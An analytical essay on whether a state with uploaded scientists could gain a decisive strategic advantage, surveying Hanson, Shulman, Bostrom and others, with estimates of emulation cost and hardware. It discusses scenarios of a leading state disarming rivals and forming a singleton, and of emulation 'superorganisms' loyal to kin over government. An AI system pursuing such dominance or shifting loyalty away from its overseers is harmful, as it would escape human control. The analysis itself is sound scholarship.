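# Would the first state to upload its scientists gain a decisive strategic advantage?

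## What uploaded scientists and a decisive strategic advantage are

An upload is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind by emulating that person's brain. A state that could upload its best scientists could run many copies of each one, and could run them faster than living brains think. If only one state had this ability, it might gain enough scientific, economic and military power to dominate its rivals. It might also gain only a few years' lead in research before other states caught up.

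The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what cheap copies of human minds would do to an economy. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, laid out a roadmap for the technology needed to make such copies, which became the starting point for the technical field. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so all the evidence on what uploaded scientists could do for a state is indirect.

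### How an emulation would work

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as its owner would. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the job of making one into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer.

Most imaging methods don't work on large blocks of tissue, so technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces and image each piece. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap mostly thought that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Unless someone develops a non-destructive method, uploading a living scientist would kill them, so a state would have to accept that loss or scan a scientist who has just died.

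The next step is to turn the pictures into a model. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorts the cells by type and estimates how each connection behaves. Neuroscience has to supply the rules for how each type of neuron responds to a signal and how its synapses change as the person learns. If the learning rules are wrong, a model of a physicist might be able to repeat the physicist's old results but unable to produce new ones, even with the right wiring.

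Then the computer runs the model. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain has a state x(t) at time t and receives an input I. Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where f stands for the rules of change, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if its internal rules also match f. Sandberg and Bostrom loosen this definition because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so two runs from almost the same starting point will drift apart. An emulation therefore only has to behave as the original might have behaved, and need not predict what the scientist would actually have done.

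Uploading does not require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. The comparison assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some size the details stop mattering, so a modeller can replace the chemistry inside a synapse, for example, with a simple rule for its effects. Most of the workshop's experts put the cut-off somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells. If there is no such cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible and the question of strategic advantage does not arise.

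Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for emulation, and a state that wants scientists needs a fairly high one. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and could learn, but it would not reproduce any particular person, so the state would have to educate it from scratch. An "individual" emulation retains most of one person's memories and skills. A "social role-fit" emulation can do all the tasks of some human job. The state needs an emulation that is both individual and social role-fit, with research as the job. The emulation does not need to be conscious or count as the same person as the original. Those questions matter enormously to the upload, but they do not affect how much research it produces.

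An upload that is almost accurate may still be worthless. Hanson expects that a model that got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and that even a good model would do the same without some connection to the world. He thinks fairly crude eyes and fingers would be enough for work such as mathematics. Chemistry would presumably require better ones.

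### What a state could do with an upload

The biggest difference between an uploaded scientist and a living one is that the upload can be copied. A state that wants another first-rate physicist today has to find a talented young person and wait many years. If it has an uploaded physicist, it can copy the program as it currently is onto a second computer, and Hanson points out that the copy is ready to work at once. The two are identical at first but diverge as they have different experiences, and neither knows what the other has learnt until they talk. The state could also copy a whole team that already works well together instead of forming a new one.

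An upload's speed-up is the number of hours of thinking it does in one hour of calendar time. Suppose a state ran 1,000 copies at a speed-up of 10. If each copy did as much per hour of thinking as a living colleague, the state would get 10,000 researcher-years of work in each calendar year, a researcher-year being the work one human scientist does in a year. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal productivity. Copies help most with problems that can be split into parts, while speed helps most where each step has to wait for the one before. Neither makes a cell culture grow faster, and Hanson observes that the outside world, including its computers, would seem sluggish to a fast upload. He also suspects that a large family of copies would suffer from thinking too much alike in trades that prize creativity, and research is surely one of those.

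Saving and restoring uploads would protect against losing them, and would also change how a laboratory runs. A manager could save an uploaded chemist who was rested and fully briefed, then start a copy from that file for every new task. She could set fifty copies to work on fifty approaches to a problem, keep the one that made progress and delete the rest. Backups would also help with ageing. Hanson allows that an upload might lose its ability to learn, or its sanity, after hundreds or thousands of subjective years, in which case its employer would go back to a younger version.

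In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A state that employed them would have a workforce that was well coordinated as well as large, but the workers in its most sensitive laboratories would be more loyal to their own kin than to the government.

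### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. A state can have the richest economy and the strongest army on Earth and still fall short of this. Its rivals can refuse its demands if they can hurt it badly when it attacks or can combine against it, and they can wait if they expect to catch up. The lead becomes decisive only when rivals have none of these options.

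*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, treats the concept as relative to the holder's situation. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The page also distinguishes domination from the power to threaten destruction, and suggests that domination may require safety from existing and future attacks. Several states can already threaten enormous destruction without ruling the world.

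A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, according to a rough estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. With a 1,000-fold increase, he estimated, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. His figures appear in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's session on the book *Superintelligence*. A large state starts with trillions of dollars, so it needs a far smaller multiple, but across its whole economy and not just in its laboratories.

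Christiano was answering another commenter, diegocaleiro, who had argued that the team would only have to outproduce the part of the world that matters in a fight, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. In the same reply, Christiano conceded a different exception, that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if the world suddenly came to value one resource far above the rest. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. This is all forum argument with round numbers, but uploaded scientists could plausibly be such a resource, since the state that had them would hold something scarce whose value nobody had anticipated.

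The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to build a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, so the term is much broader than "world government".

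A state could hold a decisive advantage and choose not to use it, and countries could form a singleton by agreement without any of them having dominated the others first. Bostrom links a decisive advantage to a singleton because an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that judgement is about the very long run and lends little support to the idea that one state with uploads would be the one to do it.

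### The chain from copies to dominance

Getting from a building full of computers to world domination takes several steps, and each of them is a separate claim about the world:

1. The state can run enough copies, fast enough and cheaply enough, to enlarge its scientific workforce substantially.
2. The larger workforce does more useful research, instead of repeating itself or queueing for the same instruments.
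3. The research turns into better technology and more economic output.
4. The technology and output give the state military superiority, to the point where rivals can neither defend themselves nor retaliate.
5. The superiority lasts, even though rivals try to build uploads of their own, steal them or destroy them.

The chain holds only if every link holds, so its probability is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where p₁ is the probability that the claim about copies is true and each later p is the probability that its claim is true given all the earlier ones. Someone who gives every link 80% should give the chain about 33%, and someone who gives every link 90% should give it about 59%. Someone who is certain of four links but gives the military one 10% should give the chain 10%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not anyone's estimates.

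Each link in the list also has to be strong enough. A state whose uploads raised its research output by a tenth would satisfy the claim about research but get nowhere near military superiority. A single discovery, such as a reliable way to find and disable an enemy's missiles, could also lead from research to military power with hardly any economic growth in between. All of this has to happen within the lead time, which is the calendar time between the first state's working uploads and the first rival's, unless the state finds a way to extend that lead.

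### Secret monopolies, known monopolies and AI researchers

How the chain plays out depends heavily on what rivals know. Under a secret monopoly, they take no countermeasures because they don't know the uploads exist. This makes the early links easier, since the state can add copies and accumulate results without interference. Secrecy makes the later links harder because new products, new weapons and unexplained new wealth are all clues to the uploads' existence, so a state that wants to keep them completely secret has to hide most of their useful results.

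If rivals know about the monopoly, the state can use its uploads openly, but the rivals can respond. They can start crash programmes, threaten war before the gap widens, or steal a copy of an upload. Hanson worried about theft from the upload's point of view, because pirates could turn a single stolen copy into millions of enslaved ones. The same theft would give a rival state a trained scientist in one file, and the rival would then need only the computers and software to run it.

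A complete surprise may be the less likely of these two situations. In its overview *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours predicts that researchers will very probably emulate simple organisms, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before they emulate people, which would give the world some warning. But rivals who know that human emulation is close may still not know who has achieved it.

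Digital researchers could also be AI systems that are not emulations of anyone. Like uploads, they can be copied, run fast, saved and deleted by their owners, so their record is useful evidence about what happens when a laboratory can duplicate its staff. It is much weaker evidence about the value of duplicating a particular great scientist, because an AI system lacks that scientist's memories and trained judgement. 80,000 Hours considers a whole-brain emulation more likely than other AI to have humanlike motives, but doubts that those motives would survive in so strange an environment. It adds that emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI.

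Unlike uploads, AI systems that can do research already exist, and no single state has a monopoly on them. If a state uploaded its scientists when its rivals had capable AI systems, its lead would be limited to what the uploads could do that those systems could not.

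## The argument that a short lead would be enough

The first state to upload its scientists might have only a year or so before its rivals did the same. In papers and blog posts between 2008 and 2011, Shulman argued that this could be enough for a decisive advantage. In his scenario, uploads do far more research than living scientists, and some of that research makes uploads better and cheaper, so research keeps speeding up. The state turns the results into goods and weapons within its lead time, and rivals obtain few of those results until they have uploads of their own. If all of these premises are true, a head start of months could be worth decades of ordinary progress.

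### Better workers as well as more of them

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman argues that starting each task from a saved copy of a rested upload might multiply productivity severalfold, at least for tasks that take less than about an hour. He bases this on how much people's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and cites studies of long hospital shifts and of rest breaks at computers. For a longer task, a copy would first learn the background, the employer would save that copy, and new copies of it would do the work in short pieces. Much research is hard to divide this way because somebody has to keep the whole problem in mind, so scientists might gain less than other workers.

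Shulman treats this as a one-time multiplier and expects more from training, where the gains can build on one another. A state could teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and start the next round from the best ones. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the state would keep the improved copies and delete the failures. Nobody has data on how far such training could go, because nobody has ever been able to train many copies of the same person.

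He then combines these gains with Hanson's estimates of growth in an economy of emulations, where output might double every few weeks. At that pace, he writes, a major productivity advantage "could quickly give a single nation a preponderance of economic and military power". If the rest of the world hardly grows, a country that starts with a tenth of world output and doubles its economy every four weeks overtakes all the others combined in about 13 weeks. He adds that a large enough lead might let the leading country disarm the others.

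The countries that fall behind in this passage are those that lack self-sacrificing emulations or have banned them, and Shulman thinks they might drop their bans to keep up. A country that can't make uploads at all doesn't have that option, so the argument fits a technological monopoly even better than it fits his own case. But doubling in weeks is a forecast for an economy full of emulations, whose factories and power stations grow just as fast. A state with one building of uploaded scientists would first have to build that economy.

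### From years of thinking to years of technology

If the lead time is L years and the speed-up is k, each upload gets k × L years of thinking before the rival's first upload starts work. A one-year lead gives 5 years of thinking at a speed-up of 5 and 100 years at a speed-up of 100. Even if the rival's uploads then think at the same speed, the rival stays a calendar year behind until it finds a way to catch up.

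*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) described how Hanson expected the first uploads to reach the market, and people who replied imagined very different speeds. The economist James Miller guessed that the first upload might think at a tenth of human speed, which would make a one-year lead worth about five weeks of human thinking. Shulman wrote of thousandfold and even millionfold speed-ups. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em*, his book on an economy of emulations, that an emulation's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so one upload running at 100 times normal speed would cost about as much to run as 100 uploads at normal speed.

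A hundred years of thinking by uploads does not by itself amount to a hundred years of technological progress, partly because that progress comes from the work of millions of people. Suppose the rest of the world employs 10 million researchers, and that an upload does as much per hour of thinking as one of them. In a one-year lead, 1,000 uploads running 100 times faster than humans would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, which the rest of the world does in about four days. A million uploads at the same speed would do 100 million researcher-years, which would take the rest of the world ten years. So the argument works only if the uploads are very numerous as well as fast, unless each uploaded genius is worth thousands of ordinary researchers.

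Research also involves waiting for the outside world. If a fraction f of the time in a project goes on thinking, and only the thinking speeds up, the whole project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times faster. Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives the following amounts of progress for a one-year lead, measured in years at the old pace:

| Share of project time spent thinking | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 100 |
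|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 years | 100 years |
| 99% | 4.8 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 3.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast scientists can only double its pace. The formula slightly underestimates the speedup from uploading, because a state could run more experiments in parallel, and scientists with decades to think could probably design better ones. The share of time spent waiting also varies by field, from almost none in mathematics and codebreaking to most of it in vaccine and submarine development.

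The state would still have to build whatever the uploads design. Shulman suggested that automated factories using nanotechnology might double in number in significantly less than a week. If so, manufacturing would hardly delay the state. But someone could accept everything he says about uploads and still reject this prediction about factories.

### Uploads that improve uploads

Uploaded researchers would spend little time waiting for the outside world if they worked on the software that runs uploads. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that this work would set off an intelligence explosion, in which digital researchers make rapid progress by improving the technology that creates digital researchers. His scenario starts when running an uploaded engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a living one. Before that point, a few thousand people of mixed ability had been making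 good progress. A government could now give the project a large fraction of the country's server farms and run millions of copies of the best of them.

He uses three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency, e, is how many uploads one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

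ds/dt = h × e(s),

because the number of researchers at work is h × e, and e depends on how much they have already learnt.

The pace of progress depends on how efficiency, e, rises with the stock of knowledge, s. If efficiency doubles each time the stock of knowledge doubles, knowledge grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If efficiency rises by only 41% each time, every doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. If it quadruples, every doubling takes half as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, though the project would run into physical limits well before that.

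Shulman claims that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring an immediate explosion. Strictly, the equation doesn't imply this. With h fixed, the time needed to reach any level of knowledge is proportional to 1/h, so ten times the hardware gets the project to each level in a tenth of the time without changing the shape of the curve. Progress that would have fizzled out still does, only sooner. Even so, the speedup would be very valuable to a state with a one-year lead, because it could make ten years' worth of software gains before its rivals began.

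Shulman applied the idea to arms races in a 2011 abstract written with Stuart Armstrong. They expect AI to endanger the balance of power by speeding up the arrival of new weapons. They don't expect better drones to upset it, since a country that lags slightly can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But when weapons advance quickly enough, a rival only months behind may be "many technological generations behind", and they think a gap of that size is much more likely than a one-generation gap to let the leader safely disarm its rivals. For example, if a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years, and research and production together go 40 times faster, a new generation arrives every three months and a rival one year behind is four generations behind.

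The abstract is about AI, but *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) had already applied the same comparison with nuclear weapons to both AI and emulations of human brains. The multiplier in the example has to cover production as well as research, and speeding up both is much harder than speeding up thought. The states that were behind in the nuclear race took years to catch up, but neither side was improving its weapons 40 times faster than usual.

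### How far ahead the leader would be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared the usual gap between rival projects with the time it takes a machine to go from human-level ability to something vastly more capable than people. To estimate the gap, he looked at six Cold War technologies. The leader was ahead of its nearest follower by about 49 months for fission bombs, 36 for fusion bombs, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles, and 60 for missiles that carry several warheads. Even the one-month gap would give an upload eight years of thinking if it ran 100 times faster than a human, though only five months if it ran 5 times faster.

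If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thinks a transition of intermediate length could have either outcome, and that a leader might win even if the two projects overlap. In his example, the transition takes a year and the leader starts it six months early. After nine months the machine reaches a crossover point, beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and it completes the transition three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach its own crossover until month 15.

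The result depends on most of the progress coming at the end. KatjaGrace noted in her reading group that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Bostrom's six cases all come from a contest between two superpowers, and the side that was behind often had spies and published papers to help it. He expects that globalisation and surveillance may shorten typical gaps but not eliminate them, because a project that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

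Bostrom's remarks on emulation give this argument mixed support. He expects the first emulation to come from a large, well-funded project, because making it is a huge engineering job that might need hundreds of scanning machines. Afterwards the work is mostly software. Programmers could add neurons to parts of the cortex and see what happens, look for simpler models of each neuron, and tidy up the code. He therefore expects progress to become much easier just after the first success, and perhaps harder again once the project has taken the easy gains. That pattern favours a state with a short lead, since the easy gains come first.

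The gains from a short lead may depend on which part of the technology arrives last. If scanning or modelling is the last obstacle, computers will be plentiful by then and nobody will have made the software efficient. But the first human-level machine might need a very expensive supercomputer, and then the state couldn't quickly add more copies. Bostrom also suggests that one scanned brain might be enough to capture most of the economic benefit, because its copies could train in different fields. If he's right, a state would gain less than it expects from scanning many of its best scientists.

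### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to the 2010 paper, Hanson distinguishes the claim that evolution in general favours groups with shared values from the claim that emulations would find such groups especially easy to form. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, but points out that in both species and human organisations, small groups share values much more closely than large ones. A firm, for example, has more of a common purpose than a nation. Two people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly, and keeping millions of minds in agreement while they adapt to different jobs might be difficult.

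Hanson also thinks that Shulman's method of copying one trusted version again and again would make the state less innovative. Once copies have worked on different problems, there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind, and the single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. This matters a great deal for science, where the state wants new ideas. Hanson suggests that selecting and moulding people for extreme loyalty might also reduce their mental agility.

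Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains anyway. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concedes that workers trained for one range of tasks would often all be copies of the same person, and would find it a bit easier to cooperate. But he says this shows at most that organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

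Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that emulations would merge into a single power, but a weaker one to the claim about one nation getting ahead. A state doesn't need a superorganism to benefit from rested, well-trained copies. If ordinary contracts can deliver most of the gains, a state with a monopoly on uploads can get them too. The reply also doesn't address the speed of growth, a part of the argument that Shulman took from Hanson's own work.

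### Growth that stays at home and growth that spreads

Hanson made his main objection to a national takeover in his 2008 post, part of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Hanson can't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts the leading project would get much more than a year ahead. News of a success would attract enormous investment. The leader would then find the revenue from selling its uploads irresistible, even if sales made leaks more likely. The first project to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one, or the first to make one cheaply.

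He argues that the size of a lead depends mostly on how easily innovations spread to rivals. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He allows that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

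However, the one-year lead Hanson estimates is long enough for Shulman's argument. At a speed-up of 100, it is the 100-year case in the table. Hanson also expects the leader to find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude easily at first. A gain of three orders of magnitude would let a state run 1,000 times as many uploads on the same computers. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could do this without driving the uploads insane could also make them smarter. Hanson replied that the savings would come from removing needless detail from the first emulations. This seems right, and removing that detail wouldn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Even if the uploads were no smarter, a workforce 1,000 times larger would be a big advantage.

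The dispute is mostly about leaks and trade. Shulman answered that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer, and that a government which understood the technology would take over any private firm that had it. A national project wouldn't have to sell anything. Hanson countered with opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using an upload instead of renting it out. Using an upload that could earn a million dollars elsewhere costs its owner a million dollars, so making uploads cheaply gives no special advantage in research. This argument applies better to a firm in an open market than to a government that cares more about security than revenue. Shulman added that selling the technology would destroy the monopoly that made it valuable.

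A leader might even gain from other people's openness. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) answers the view, which he paraphrases on the site AI Impacts, that growth will spread among many projects through trade and theft and that coalitions will balance the leader. In his toy model, each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or hoard them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose nine projects each make 10 innovations a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 15 and hoards them. After one year the tenth can use 105 innovations and the others 90. After two years it can use 210 and the others 180, even though the nine together make more innovations each year than the tenth.

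The absolute gap grows every year in this example, but the leader stays only 17% ahead. The model shows that a project can pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world, as long as the others keep publishing their ideas. Rivals who knew about the uploads would have an obvious reason to stop publishing and share only among themselves. If they did, the leader would have 15 innovations a year to their 90.

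Rival states might also have AI systems that could substitute for uploaded scientists. An online essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, the calculation of lead time would apply to AI instead.

### Which disagreements someone could measure

Shulman and Armstrong say that the outcome depends on how fast the leading project advances relative to how fast its technology spreads. Suppose the leader makes *a* years of ordinary progress per calendar year, and rivals learn to use each discovery after a delay of *d* years. While the leader has the only uploads, rivals are about *a* × *d* years of ordinary progress behind, however long the monopoly lasts. With a three-month delay, they are two and a half years behind if the leader moves at ten times the normal pace, and more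 than twelve if it moves at 50 times. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, but not if leaks also sped up tenfold or more. In the formula, multiplying *a* by ten and dividing *d* by ten leaves the gap unchanged.

Researchers can already study how long rivals take to reproduce a secret technology and how much of a laboratory's time is spent waiting. They can also track how fast the efficiency of complex software improves as people put more work into it, which is the closest available evidence on how e rises with s. These findings would come from human projects, so they could mislead in either direction. Bostrom points out that a follower too far behind may be unable to absorb what it learns, so d could grow as the gap widens. A rival with human scientists might need five years to understand ten years of stolen results, but stealing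 a working upload could end the lead almost at once.

Other questions can't be answered until the first uploads exist, such as whether a thousand copies of one physicist would stay friends, or how much they would learn from a training programme that tested a million versions of them. Hanson and Shulman both based their guesses on what humans are like, and at least some everyday evidence supports Hanson's guess that copies would quarrel as twins do.

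Measurement can't settle what a leading government would do or what its rivals would fear. Hanson thinks uploads are no more winner-take-all than other technologies that cut costs, and that people who expect a war and plan for it often get one. Shulman thinks states that can safely disarm their rivals will tend to do so, and he wanted treaties with inspections to prevent a race. Both could be right. A government that believed Shulman would have good reason to keep its uploads secret, refuse to trade and put everything into research, which are the conditions under which his argument is strongest.

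## How many copies a state could run, how fast and at what cost

In Shulman's scenario, a government runs millions of copies of its best engineers, each thinking many times faster than a person. Whether any state could do that depends on how much computing power one upload needs, which nobody can measure until the first one runs. For now, engineers can only estimate it by scaling up from models of small animals.

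### From worms to mice

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), published 17 years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the 300 or so neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

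Mapping has gone better than recording. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections, and researchers have complete ones for the roundworm and the adult fruit fly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported a newer map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

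The fly is the best test of whether a map of a brain is enough to make it work. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. When they fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the activity that spread through the model roughly matched recordings from real flies. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected the model to a virtual body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the brain model receives signals from a virtual environment, and its motor signals move a fly in a physics simulator. In the company's video, the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

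Eon called this the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. But the brain model was already public, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. Libero.it's *Il cervello di un moscerino “trasferito” su un chip* made the more serious criticism that no peer-reviewed paper shows the behaviour comes from the connectome alone. If the software for the body supplies most of the movement, we can learn very little about the brain from the video.

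Similar doubts apply to the amateur projects that had virtual flies play video games after the male fly's map was released. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) checked the projects whose source code he could find. Most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single music track and made little use of its vision. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

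A state could run larger simulations today, but none of them copies an individual, so none could do a scientist's work. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used general databases of cell types and connections, so it has no particular mouse's memories. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers.

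### Stanford's digital twin

In November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Headlines about it could easily give the impression that uploads are close, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project. The outlet says that questions remain about whether it is useful or feasible.

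The scanning is harmless because it stays outside the skull. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes an MRI scanner that locates activity to within about a millimetre and magnetic sensors that time it to the millisecond. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons. The institute hypothesises that a model matching both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will predict brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can record. Even if that works, the model could predict how a physicist's brain responds to a film without containing her knowledge of physics.

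Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember it or say that it couldn't. Stanford's twin would be closer to the diary model.

Researchers who build digital twins of the brain tend to make modest claims about them. Andreas Tolias led work on a model of the mouse visual cortex that can predict responses to kinds of images it was not trained on. He told Stanford University (2025) that he expects digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain". A review described in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* concludes that a twin's accuracy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power. Stanford plans to share its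 data and models with researchers everywhere, so the project would not give any state a monopoly.

### What it would cost to map a brain

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

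The next big step is a full mouse connectome. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that this would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons, who cites the report in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. He credits a gel that swells the tissue so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI software that checks the tracing.

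A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so it would cost about $240 billion at Schons's price for a mouse brain. The actual cost should be lower, since a factory for scanning brains would be more efficient than a laboratory. The imaging alone would cost perhaps $4 billion, according to the 2026 online essay that expressed doubt that emulations would ever compete with purpose-built AI. This estimate assumes microscopes as fast as the fastest light microscopes and sharp enough to trace every connection, which nobody has built yet.

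Schons expects emulations of flies or fish larvae within years and thinks a running human brain emulation is likely in the next few decades. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks very optimistic next to his estimate that mapping a mouse brain alone would take five years.

The map also leaves out how the synapses change. The methods that image every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers see each synapse once and can't watch it change. They would have to work out the rules for these changes from other experiments, such as growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining them at different times. The online essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Most existing models hold the synapses fixed. A scientist emulated that way couldn't form new memories,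 so she would lose track of any problem that took longer than a few minutes.

### From one brain to 20,000 chips

The same essay gives a rough estimate of how much hardware one upload would need. The author wrote the essay with the AI model Claude, which produced most of the appendices containing the calculations, but the steps are simple enough to check.

The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The program updates each of them 10,000 times a second, which takes 3.45 million operations a second for a neuron and 80,000 for a synapse:

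(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Synapses account for 98% of this computation. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for counting AI hardware, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work, so the upload would need about 209,000 of them for the arithmetic alone. In practice it would need far more, because the chips can't read every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second.

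Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so almost all the updates happen when no signal has arrived. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how it had changed since the last one. The essay assumes that this reduces the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50. With less precise arithmetic as well, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations.

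Those 5,000 chips wouldn't have enough memory for the brain, however, because the state of every synapse has to be stored even when the synapse is idle. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing the data they need for learning roughly doubles this, and storing all the values at lower precision brings the total back down to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one upload needs about 40,000 chips.

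The essay's central figure of 20,000 depends on programmers being able to delete enough weak synapses to shrink the brain to about 2 petabytes. Its optimistic figure of 10,000 depends on shrinking it to 1 petabyte. Nobody has tested such deletion on a detailed brain simulation, and some of what makes a scientist exceptional might be stored in the weak synapses, so the 40,000 figure seems safer for a first upload.

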